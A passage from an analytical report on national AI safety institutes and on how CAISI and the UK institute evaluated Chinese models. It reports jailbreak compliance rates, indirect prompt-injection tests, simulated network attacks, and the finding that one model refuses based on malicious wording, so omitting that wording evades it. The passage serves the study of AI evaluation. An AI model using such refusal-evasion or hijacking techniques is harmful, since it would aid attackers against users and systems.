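If *p* is 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Even at 2.5%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 22%. These figures assume that a failed attempt does not alert the victim, which in practice it may. The test gives good reason to take the model seriously as a hacking tool, although its exact success rate remains very uncertain.

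Ranking models is harder. Suppose the first model succeeded in two of its ten attempts and another failed all ten. If the two were equally good, two successes in 20 attempts would both go to the same model about 47% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence that the first model is more dangerous. Counting how many of the 32 stages each model reached would help, because a model that always fails at stage 30 is clearly ahead of one that always fails at stage 3.

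These calculations don't account for attacks that nobody tried. An institute can reduce statistical error by repeating a test, but finding a new kind of jailbreak requires inventive testers and enough time.

### Who gets the results

The developer needs the most detailed findings because it has to fix the faults. The government may need findings that would be dangerous to publish, such as which steps of making a poison the model explained correctly. The public doesn't need those details but should know which version of the model the institute tested, what access it had, how many times it ran the tests, what happened, and what the developer changed afterwards.

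The Korean institute published almost no detailed figures from its assessments until 15 June 2026, when it released a joint report with Singapore. That report identified the models only as A, B and C. Developers and researchers can learn about agents in general from anonymous results, but a hospital cannot use them to choose an agent.

The director has promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company refuses, and Lee Na-yeon reports that he may still leave out some names at a company's request. This is a clear improvement, but companies with bad results have the most reason to refuse. Suppose the institute tests five safe models and five unsafe ones, and that developers refuse publication for 10% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones. On average, the institute would publish results for 4.5 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, so about 69% of the published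 models would be safe, compared with 50% of those tested.

The institute could reduce this problem by naming the companies that refuse. For national models, the government could also make consent to publication a condition of its support, as Japan's Digital Agency did with the companies that offered it models.

### Staff, money and legal powers

The table compares the four institutes with recent staff and budget figures. Most of the figures come from the Korean member of parliament's office, as reported by Kim Dong-won, with budgets converted at about 1,350 won to the dollar.

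| Institute | Host | Staff | Budget | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science and technology ministry | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | $90 million | Yes, by agreement |
| United States (CAISI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | 34, with 80 planned | $17 million | Yes, by agreement with five companies |
| South Korea | ETRI, a research institute under the science ministry | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | $6.6 million | None by August 2026 |
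| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 31, with 60 planned for 2026 and 200 later | More than $59 million | Proposed by the ruling party |

These figures are not strictly comparable. South Korea's staff figure leaves out its policy and research offices, and Japan's budget includes a large supplement and covers "related" spending. Estimates of the American centre's staff also vary. AISI Japan gives about 60, while the Cabinet Office's *ベンチマーク構築プロジェクトへの期待* (2026) gives about 30, using information from 2024. The two estimates may count different people. Counting staff differently would not close the gap between Britain's more than 100 technical staff and South Korea's six testers.

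The money set aside for Nvidia chips alone in the government's new programme for a more powerful national model is more than 400 times the Korean institute's annual budget.

More money would not solve every problem. AISI Japan says limits on public servants' pay make it hard to recruit AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere. Expanding from 31 people to 200 will be difficult if salaries stay the same. The institute also says it is slow to react because some of its staff hold posts at other public bodies, each with its own rules for handling information.

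None of the four institutes can order a company to hand over an unreleased model. Britain's is part of a ministry but was set up without a regulator's powers, and the American institute, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows the science ministry to run a safety institute but provides no way to obtain models before release. Japan's institute provides technical support when the government investigates harm under the country's AI Act.

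An institute's access to models depends on what it can offer a company. Britain's institute has experienced testers and priority use of national computing resources worth £1.5 billion, so a developer gets valuable testing in return for its cooperation. The United States also has influence because it can force a company to withdraw a model, as it showed with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. A small institute has neither advantage. Companies have little reason to give it early access until its staff have experience with the newest models, but the staff have trouble getting that experience without early access.

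### Japan's map of national approaches

Murakami (村上, 2026), in *AISIの活動紹介*, sorts the world's institutes into four models:

- Britain and the United States build up the government's own ability to test, and so gain a technical lead.
- The European Union relies on the AI Act and the rules of its market.
- Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source software and research communities to bring AI into society.
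- Japan has companies and government write benchmarks together, and the government uses them to test models and carry out policy.

The first group fits what the two institutes do, though Britain's is several times larger. Britain's institute also releases its testing software for free, which makes it a leader in open source too. The European entry is fair but incomplete.

South Korea seems to be in the wrong group. Its institute runs models itself to test them for hacking, biological risks and weak safeguards, and its director has said that it is trying to catch up with Britain. It is a much smaller version of Britain's institute. South Korea also has AssurAI, a benchmark written jointly by a public standards association, universities and companies, which is close to Murakami's description of Japan.

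Singapore's institute provides tools for testing language models. Singapore also hosts an international red-teaming challenge, which the Japanese institute joined in January 2026 along with private security companies.

Some of the work described for Japan is still planned. AISI Japan's list of its work in fiscal 2025 includes guides, software, joint exercises and the start of the JAI-Trust benchmark, but no verdict on any named model. It lists "having the ability to evaluate by itself" as future work. So far it has mainly helped companies do their own testing, for example by publishing a guide to safety evaluation. The latest edition, summarised in AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026), covers who should carry out an evaluation and when.

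In December 2025 a committee of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a much larger role for the institute, in which the world's developers would commission it to test their most advanced models before release. It would at first work with other agencies and private companies, and later do the testing itself, according to the Cabinet Office. The institute had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic two months earlier, which gives it a contact at one leading developer. But in a May 2026 presentation, Murakami still described the British institute's ability to test models itself as something Japan was working towards.

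### India's institute

Murakami's map does not include India. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) recommends giving the IndiaAI Safety Institute enough resources to do research, draft standards, develop benchmarks and testing methods, and advise regulators and companies. The recommended duties do not include testing particular models.

The institute does not appear to have published a test of any of India's own models, including those that Sarvam and BharatGen presented in February 2026. Buyers therefore have to rely on the developers' claims and whatever academic researchers find.

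India has also promoted the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks and testing methods for countries with limited resources. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group behind it, said in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) that the Commons had not received enough money to develop anything new. For now, it will collect other people's work and make it easier to find. This could save a small institute months of effort, but the institute would still need someone to run the tests.

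### South Korea's first published evaluation

On 29 December 2025, South Korea's science ministry announced the results of its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The institute ran the evaluation with TTA, the standards association that helped to build AssurAI. The ministry said Kanana had scored higher on safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, from the French company Mistral AI.

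MLex describes the tests as the country's own evaluation tools, but does not give their names or the scores. Without the scores, a reader cannot tell how large Kanana's lead was or whether the model was safe in absolute terms. For example, a model that gives harmful answers to 30% of dangerous questions is safer than one that does so for 40%, but it is still unfit for use in a school.

The names of the tests matter too. If the December evaluation used AssurAI, Kakao had helped to write part of its own exam.

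The two rivals were also easy to beat. Both came out in 2024, about a year and a half before the announcement, and Google and Alibaba had since released newer open models. Korean was not among the eight languages Meta officially supported in Llama 3.1, and Mistral itself warned that its small 0.3 model had no moderation mechanisms. In the trial by AssurAI's developers, Llama 3.1 had the lowest safety rating of the four models tested. The comparison also cannot have covered images, because both rivals handle only text, though MLex describes Kanana as multimodal.

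The testers may have chosen older open models because they are free, well documented and easy to run, which suits a first attempt, and the ministry presented the exercise partly as a way to build expertise. The exercise shows that Korean testers could put three models through the same tests, and that Kanana was probably safer in Korean than two older models still in use, but not that it was safer than what a Korean company would have considered buying in December 2025.

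### Forty-two models, none before release

In May 2026 the Korean institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had assessed between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gave the models' names and the subjects of the tests but no results. In August the ministry confirmed to Money Today that the institute had assessed none of the 42 models before their release.

Forty-two models in 16 months is a lot for six testers. If all six were there throughout and did nothing else, they had 96 person-months, or about 2.3 per model. That is plenty of time to run benchmarks and do some red teaming, but a thorough series of agent tasks could take all of it. The institute probably examined some models much more closely than others, and a list of model names does not show which ones.

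Testing after release still has value, because a company can update a closed model and a buyer can wait for the results. But by then the developer has already made its decisions, and users may already have run into the faults. If the weights are public, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

The ministry defended its record by comparing it with those of other countries. It told Money Today that public bodies had very rarely tested commercial models and published the results. It said Britain had only two such projects, both joint with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had none.

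The claim about Britain is wrong, because the same article describes the British institute's published report on the OpenAI model that completed the simulated attack. The ministry also left out CAISI's publications, such as its July 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The ministry seems to be right about Japan, at least for named models. Singapore is less clear, since it had published the June report on AI agents jointly with the ministry's own institute, but the report didn't name the models.

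South Korea's record is also weaker than the ministry implied. The institute has published results by name for only one model, Kanana, and they were favourable. Users have only the list for the other models. Lee Na-yeon reports that people in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models, including those in the national contest, lagged behind foreign ones.

The director would like South Korea to be ready to evaluate models if the United States and China ever need a third country to do it. But he called this a hope for now and said the country would first need advanced AI technology and the ability to test it, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*.

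### Thirty days before release

On 4 August 2026 the White House discussed a more regular system of early testing with executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. Under the proposal, if a closed model posed a serious risk to national security, the company would give government testers up to 30 days with it before release. The testers would focus on the model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks.

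OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have already taken part in CAISI's early testing, but they did so by agreement. Money Today therefore overstates the requirement when it contrasts South Korea with an America where companies "must undergo" such tests. The article also reports no decision on the 30 days, which should count as a proposal unless a signed agreement or a law makes them binding.

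Thirty days would be useful but would leave little time to spare. The six Korean testers could spend six person-months on a model in that period, more than twice their average, but only if they did no other work. They would also need time to test the developer's fixes, since a change that blocks one jailbreak may leave another open. Britain's institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but a jailbreak still led the US government to restrict the model soon afterwards.

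The strangest part of the proposal is the exemption for open-weight models that the White House meeting considered. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a closed model after release can repair it or switch the model off, but it can't do this for copies of an open model that others have downloaded. Early testing is therefore more urgent for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. A defender of the exemption could reply that the strongest models are closed and that testers should start with those. That is a reasonable use of a small staff, but the argument will be less convincing if open models catch up.

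National models are often open, so testing them before publication matters to the governments that pay for them. South Korea may have no legal way to get an American company's model in advance, but it hardly needs one for the models in its own contest. The science ministry supplies the teams with chips, and in return it could require the teams to give the institute their weights a month before publication. The teams would object that a month is a long time when the ministry judges them every six months. They could hand over a nearly finished version and keep training it, but further training can weaken a model's refusals, so the institute would have to repeat at least its main safety tests on the final weights.

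## How an institute assesses another country's model

A government cannot order a foreign developer to hand over a model a month before release. But once the developer has published the weights, an institute in any country can test the model without the developer's permission. CAISI, the American institute, has tested leading Chinese models this way since 2025.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure for one of them, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions and could not add a stricter filter for the tests. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's own benchmark tests and got matching results, which is good evidence that it had set the model up properly. For the maths tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, because GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without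 it.

The official reasons for the first of these reports, given in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, were that use of Chinese models was rising fast and that their security flaws and censorship might endanger app developers, consumers and American national security. NIST has since renamed CAISI as CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's work includes assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. The center therefore assesses both how good a Chinese model is and how dangerous it is, and its reports differ in how much attention they give to each.

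### What CAISI found

| Chinese model | Published | American models compared | Capability | Safety and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind in nearly every category | Far easier to jailbreak and hijack; often repeated Chinese official narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in other languages |
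| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Mixed safeguards; censorship not covered |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested with Britain's institute | July 2026 | Leading models, not named | Well behind at hacking | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

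The GPT models come from OpenAI, and Opus and Mythos from Anthropic.

The first report used 19 benchmarks. *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, from the digital policy project CADE, says the American models solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's. When testers used jailbreaks, even DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

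An overall verdict of "behind" can hide large differences between tasks. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 93% of one set of maths problems, slightly more than GPT-5, and 40% of one hacking benchmark, compared with GPT-5's 74%.

CAISI published a sixth report, on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026, after the model's weights were public. It judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and had held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

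Others then tested the same model, which is unusual. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. On 30 October, Japan's institute published its own evaluation, which put GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The evaluation goes well beyond the institute's earlier work, which was mostly guides and software. A buyer who distrusts CAISI's motives can now check its finding against those of a private company and a second government.

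### How CAISI puts the models on one scale

The models CAISI compared did not all take the same tests, and some tests are much harder than others, so a plain average of their scores would mislead. Suppose model A solves 80% of an easy set of tasks and model B solves 50% of a hard set. These scores alone don't show which model is better. But if model C solves 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, then A did worse than C and B did better, so B is probably the strongest of the three.

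Item response theory turns this reasoning into numbers. Its inventors developed it for school and psychological tests, in which students play the part that models play here. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, and judging how able a model is requires knowing how hard the tasks it solved are, and vice versa. A program therefore estimates them all together by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures.

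CAISI then converts ability into points, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the example above, if the tasks within each set are equally hard, A's odds on the easy set are 4 and C's are 9. On the hard set, B's odds are 1 and C's are 0.25. B's odds are four times C's and A's are four-ninths of C's, so B's odds on the same task would be nine times A's. B therefore leads A by about 380 points, even though B had the lower score.

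In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999, a gap of about 200. A gap of that size divides the odds of solving a task by about 3.2. If Opus solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and DeepSeek's are about 0.32, or about a 24% chance.

| Chance that the stronger model solves the task | Chance for a model 200 points behind |
|---|---|
| 99% | 97% |
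| 90% | 74% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 3% |

The two models would seem similar on easy tasks, although the weaker one would still fail about three times as often. A town hall that wants letters summarised might accept that, but engineers working on difficult problems would notice the gap every day.

CAISI also expresses the gap in months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. Months are easier to grasp than points, but the faster American models improve, the fewer months a given gap in points represents.

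CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything. CAISI says this version predicts results well, but the assumption is strong. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, one in science and all three in maths. It did worse in hacking, programming and abstract puzzles, and CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight. A mathematics department would want different weights and might well prefer DeepSeek.

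The 200 points are also hard to check. CAISI used 16 benchmarks to fit the scale, but its table lists only nine. It also tested DeepSeek on only some of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and used item response theory to estimate the full score. Outsiders would need the results for each task to repeat the calculation.

### One success in ten attempts

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which the British institute had already used to test OpenAI's models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

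Kimi K3 completed this attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. If the true rate were 0.25%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of one or more successes in ten attempts, and if it were 44.5%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of one or fewer. Kimi K3 might therefore complete this attack almost never or nearly half the time.

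The two best American models had completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one. If Kimi K3 were as good as the better of the two, a gap at least as large as one against seven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. For one against six, the figure is about 6%, just above the conventional 5% threshold for ruling out luck. The number of completed attacks alone is therefore fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that Kimi K3 is worse.

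Much stronger evidence comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that both institutes used. It measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The American models reached the most serious outcome for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Luck cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. But all 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, and the institutes based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on this benchmark alone, so they gave that score a wider margin of error than other models' scores and called the assessment preliminary.

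Scores also depend on how the test is set up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores in the joint assessment as 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report earlier that month. The change is larger than CAISI's margin of error would suggest, so the testers had probably altered something. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is therefore less certain than its 44-point deficit to the American models.

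Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name those American models. Without the names, another laboratory cannot repeat the comparison.

The one success was on a simulated network with no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

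### Ability and willingness

A low hacking score is good news for a defence ministry but hardly matters to a hospital that wants help with discharge letters. Both should care whether the model complies with harmful requests, which is a separate question.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing attack code without stating a malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to depend more on malicious wording than on what the work could be used for, so a criminal might avoid them by leaving that wording out.

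GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one. This is a reasonable way to test refusals, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help someone trying to make a weapon.

In September 2025, tests of hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, found that even the most secure DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In July 2026, none of the public attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. The July test was demanding because the agent worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and CAISI used practice runs to choose the best of 31 attacks for each model and situation before the scored runs.

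GLM-5.2 did less well in an automated search for new attacks. It resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. CAISI ran this search on only one situation, so it is weaker evidence. Still, the 12-times figure is out of date as a general claim about Chinese models.

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safety of the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, and tested GLM-5.2 with no safeguards beyond its own training. CAISI says people would use the models this way, since anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines gets no filters unless they add some. The test is fair for a buyer who plans to run GLM-5.2 without filters, but less fair as a comparison of Chinese and American safety training, because the filters account for part of the American models' score. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own online service might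 give different results.

Anthropic's researchers made a similar comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the closed models that look better here, so this result needs independent confirmation more than the others do. The direction of the result is plausible, given what CAISI found with the previous version of GLM.

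These comparisons are less useful than they seem for judging the danger to the rest of the world, because anyone can train the refusals out of a published model. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower limit on how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse. The comparisons are more useful to a school or bank that will run the model unaltered and wants to know what its own users could get it to produce.

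### Measuring censorship

CAISI measures censorship by asking politically sensitive questions and calculating what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each model agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These percentages are not comparable with those in CAISI's September report because CAISI has since added questions.

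The language a model is used in matters. A Mexican newspaper that used Kimi K2 Thinking in Spanish would have had little to worry about, but a Taiwanese school that needed a model for Chinese would have had good reason to choose a different one.

More recent work by the testing company Vals AI suggests that the model matters as well. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions, varying the language and the information the models had about the user. The Chinese models defended the party less consistently than is commonly believed. When asked whether China violates human rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

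Both tests are hard to score fairly. Ozerov counts a response as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions or describes the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards. A true statement could therefore count as a lean if it is also an official position. Both tests also check for the influence of only one government. CAISI's reports would not help an Indonesian ministry that wanted to know whether American models favour American positions.

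### The disputed choices

#### Secret questions

DeepSeek's own figures indicate that V4 Pro performs as well as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tests, some of which outsiders cannot see.

CAISI says that it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results. Two of the nine in its table were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. One of these, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. Here are the scores on it next to those on a well-known public programming test:

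| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's score dropped no further than that of OpenAI's own small model, which suggests that PortBench may simply be harder, and so better at separating strong models from weaker ones of any nationality. DeepSeek could instead have memorized the public questions. Outsiders would have to read PortBench's questions to tell these explanations apart. CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench, which would help.

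CAISI sent its secret questions to outside online services only when it tested American models, because it ran the Chinese models on its own servers. There is no sign that anyone misused the questions.

This criticism applies less to the finding on hacking than to the finding on programming. ExploitBench and CAISI's other main hacking benchmark are both public, so any laboratory with the money can run them again. On the second benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the challenges and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%.

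#### The price comparison

In September 2025, CAISI found that American models cost about a third less than DeepSeek's for similar work. But by May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it had excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token. The price criterion removes every expensive American model before the comparison starts. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI instead compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5, because the two were about equally good at short hacking tasks. Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek at $0.28.

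CAISI's choice is defensible, since a buyer who wants value for money would look at the cheapest American model that can do the job. But GPT-5.4 mini is closed, so a hospital that has to keep patients' data on its own machines cannot use it.

#### American models without their filters

For the capability tests, CAISI and the British institute used American closed models with the developers' filters switched off to reduce refusals and measure the most each model could do. The models' refusal training stayed in place.

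This is the right choice for a government asking how far China is behind, but customers get the version with filters. A hospital security team testing its own network might find that the public version of an American model blocks work that GLM-5.2 would do. For that team, the practical gap would be smaller than the published one and might even favour GLM-5.2.

Moonshot seems to have made the opposite choice. The table in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists Anthropic's Fable 5 "w/ fallback", which presumably means that Fable's safeguards could pass some questions to a weaker model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Kimi K3 scored 93.5 and Fable 5 scored 92.6. On harder physics research problems, Fable 5 led 28.6 to 23.4.

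#### Smaller gaps on other measures

Britain's institute also tried to measure the gap in months, but only for hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a closed model from nearly seven months earlier on the network. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The testers thought they had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because they made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

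This does not really contradict CAISI, which also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier. CAISI's eight-month figure concerns a different model and a wider range of subjects, so the two figures measure different gaps.

Some general rankings show almost no gap. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 K3.1 Pro placed above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, the benchmark that South Korea used in its national contest. OpenAI has since released a stronger version. CAISI has not published a test of K3.1 Pro, and GLM-5.3 is still the latest Chinese model in NIST's list of assessments. The index and CAISI's scale could both be right, since a model can match its rivals at office work and coding and still be much worse at breaking into networks.

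### What a foreign buyer can use

Buyers have few other sources of safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31. Only nine of those 31 had results published by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, but buyers cannot rely on results they cannot see.

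Suppose a hospital in Nairobi is considering running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It can safely conclude from CAISI's report that the model is capable, because an American government body with no reason to overstate the model's abilities found that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release. For the same reason, the hospital can put more weight on the finding that public attacks failed to hijack the model. It should be more cautious about unfavourable comparisons, and check which version of the American model CAISI used and what the Chinese model lacked in the comparison.

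The findings on safeguards are useful because CAISI tested the model much as the hospital would run it. They give the hospital good reason to add a guard model and to limit what the agent can do with email and patient records. They would be less useful if the hospital fine-tuned the model first.

The report leaves several of the hospital's questions unanswered. CAISI did not test medical advice in Swahili, so the hospital would have to do that itself. CAISI also did not look for backdoors in GLM-5.2, although that is one of its official tasks, so the hospital would have to decide how far it trusts Z.ai. The hospital should also check whether the report is still current. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, and the newer model needs its own assessment because it writes attack code twice as well.

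CAISI's tables also contain only Chinese and American models, so a buyer in Seoul cannot tell from them whether a Korean model would be a better choice. South Korea's institute could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Item response theory can compare models that were run on only some of the same tests, so the institute could run Upstage's or LG's model on the public benchmarks and estimate its position on a similar scale. It would need CAISI's task-by-task results to do this properly, and it would have to be willing to publish the estimate.

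## Whether an institute can judge its own country's models

South Korea's institute could find out fairly cheaply how Upstage's model compares with Chinese and American ones. Publishing the answer might be harder, because the science ministry above the institute also supplies Upstage with chips. A sceptic could argue that an institute's praise for a model from its own country is worth little:

1. A favourable verdict is evidence only if the institute would also have published an unfavourable one.
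2. The institute depends on a government that promotes the model.
3. An institute in that position would probably keep an unfavourable verdict to itself.
4. So its favourable verdicts carry little weight.

### What a hidden failure does to a published pass

A pass can be evidence of safety even if the institute hides every failure, so the opening premise is too strong. If half of all models are safe, and an honest test passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, a model that passes has a 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) = 82% chance of being safe. Hiding the failures does not change this figure, because it does not change which models pass.

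A pass is weaker evidence of safety when an institute can choose among several results for the same model. Suppose it runs five independent tests like this one and announces a pass if the model passes any of them. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least one, but an unsafe model will too 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. The announcement then raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to only about 60%.

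Readers need to know whether the testers chose their tests beforehand and reported all of them. MLex's summary of the South Korean results for Kakao's Kanana doesn't make either clear. There is no sign that anyone picked the flattering results, but readers of the summary couldn't tell if someone had.

Hiding failures also affects what people can infer when an institute publishes no result for a model. If the institute in the example published every pass and no failures, a model it had tested but never mentioned would have only an 11% chance of being safe. If it published just one pass in ten, the chance would be 48%, and the lack of a published result would reveal almost nothing about the model's safety. The Korean institute has tested 42 models and published a named result for one, so a hospital shouldn't conclude from the missing results that the others are either good or bad.

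### Aims that pull in different directions

The premise about dependence is easier to support, partly because the institutes state their aims openly. The Korea AI Safety Institute plans to "actively support domestic AI companies" in becoming competitive and entering the global market. It is part of ETRI, which builds its own AI models.

A strict institute could serve that aim by helping exporters in the long run, since foreign buyers would value a Korean pass more if they had seen Korean models fail. But a company whose model failed would lose customers immediately, and most of the benefit would go to other companies years later. A ministry that has to defend its national contest every six months will probably give more weight to the immediate loss.

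In Japan, Murakami presents her institute as a public third party that checks safety from a neutral position. In the same presentation, she lists making Japan's AI industry more competitive as an aim, to which the institute would contribute through technical work on Japanese-led international standards. Murakami is also a managing executive officer and the chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance group. This seems a milder conflict of interest than a post at a company that builds language models, since an insurer has reasons to want accurate warnings as well as rapid adoption.

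Murakami distinguishes safety, which she defines as freedom from unacceptable risk, from *anshin*, a largely subjective peace of mind. She wants the institute to provide the information people need for both. Usually the same information serves both, but a report that a popular Japanese model gives dangerous advice would make people safer and more worried.

The American institute, CAISI, has the most explicit national loyalties. NIST promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" among the world's institutes. CAISI also renegotiated its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*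 (2026).

When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement released by NIST that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". For readers outside the United States, that warning would apply to American AI too. CAISI's staff were more careful. As MeriTalk points out, they wrote that including a model in the report did not assert its "superiority over any other model", and they warned of limitations in their methods. The staff evidently kept control of the report's caveats, but Lutnick decided how to present its findings to the public.

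### What institutes have published at home and abroad

These aims make suppression plausible but do not prove that it happens. The publication record is better evidence.

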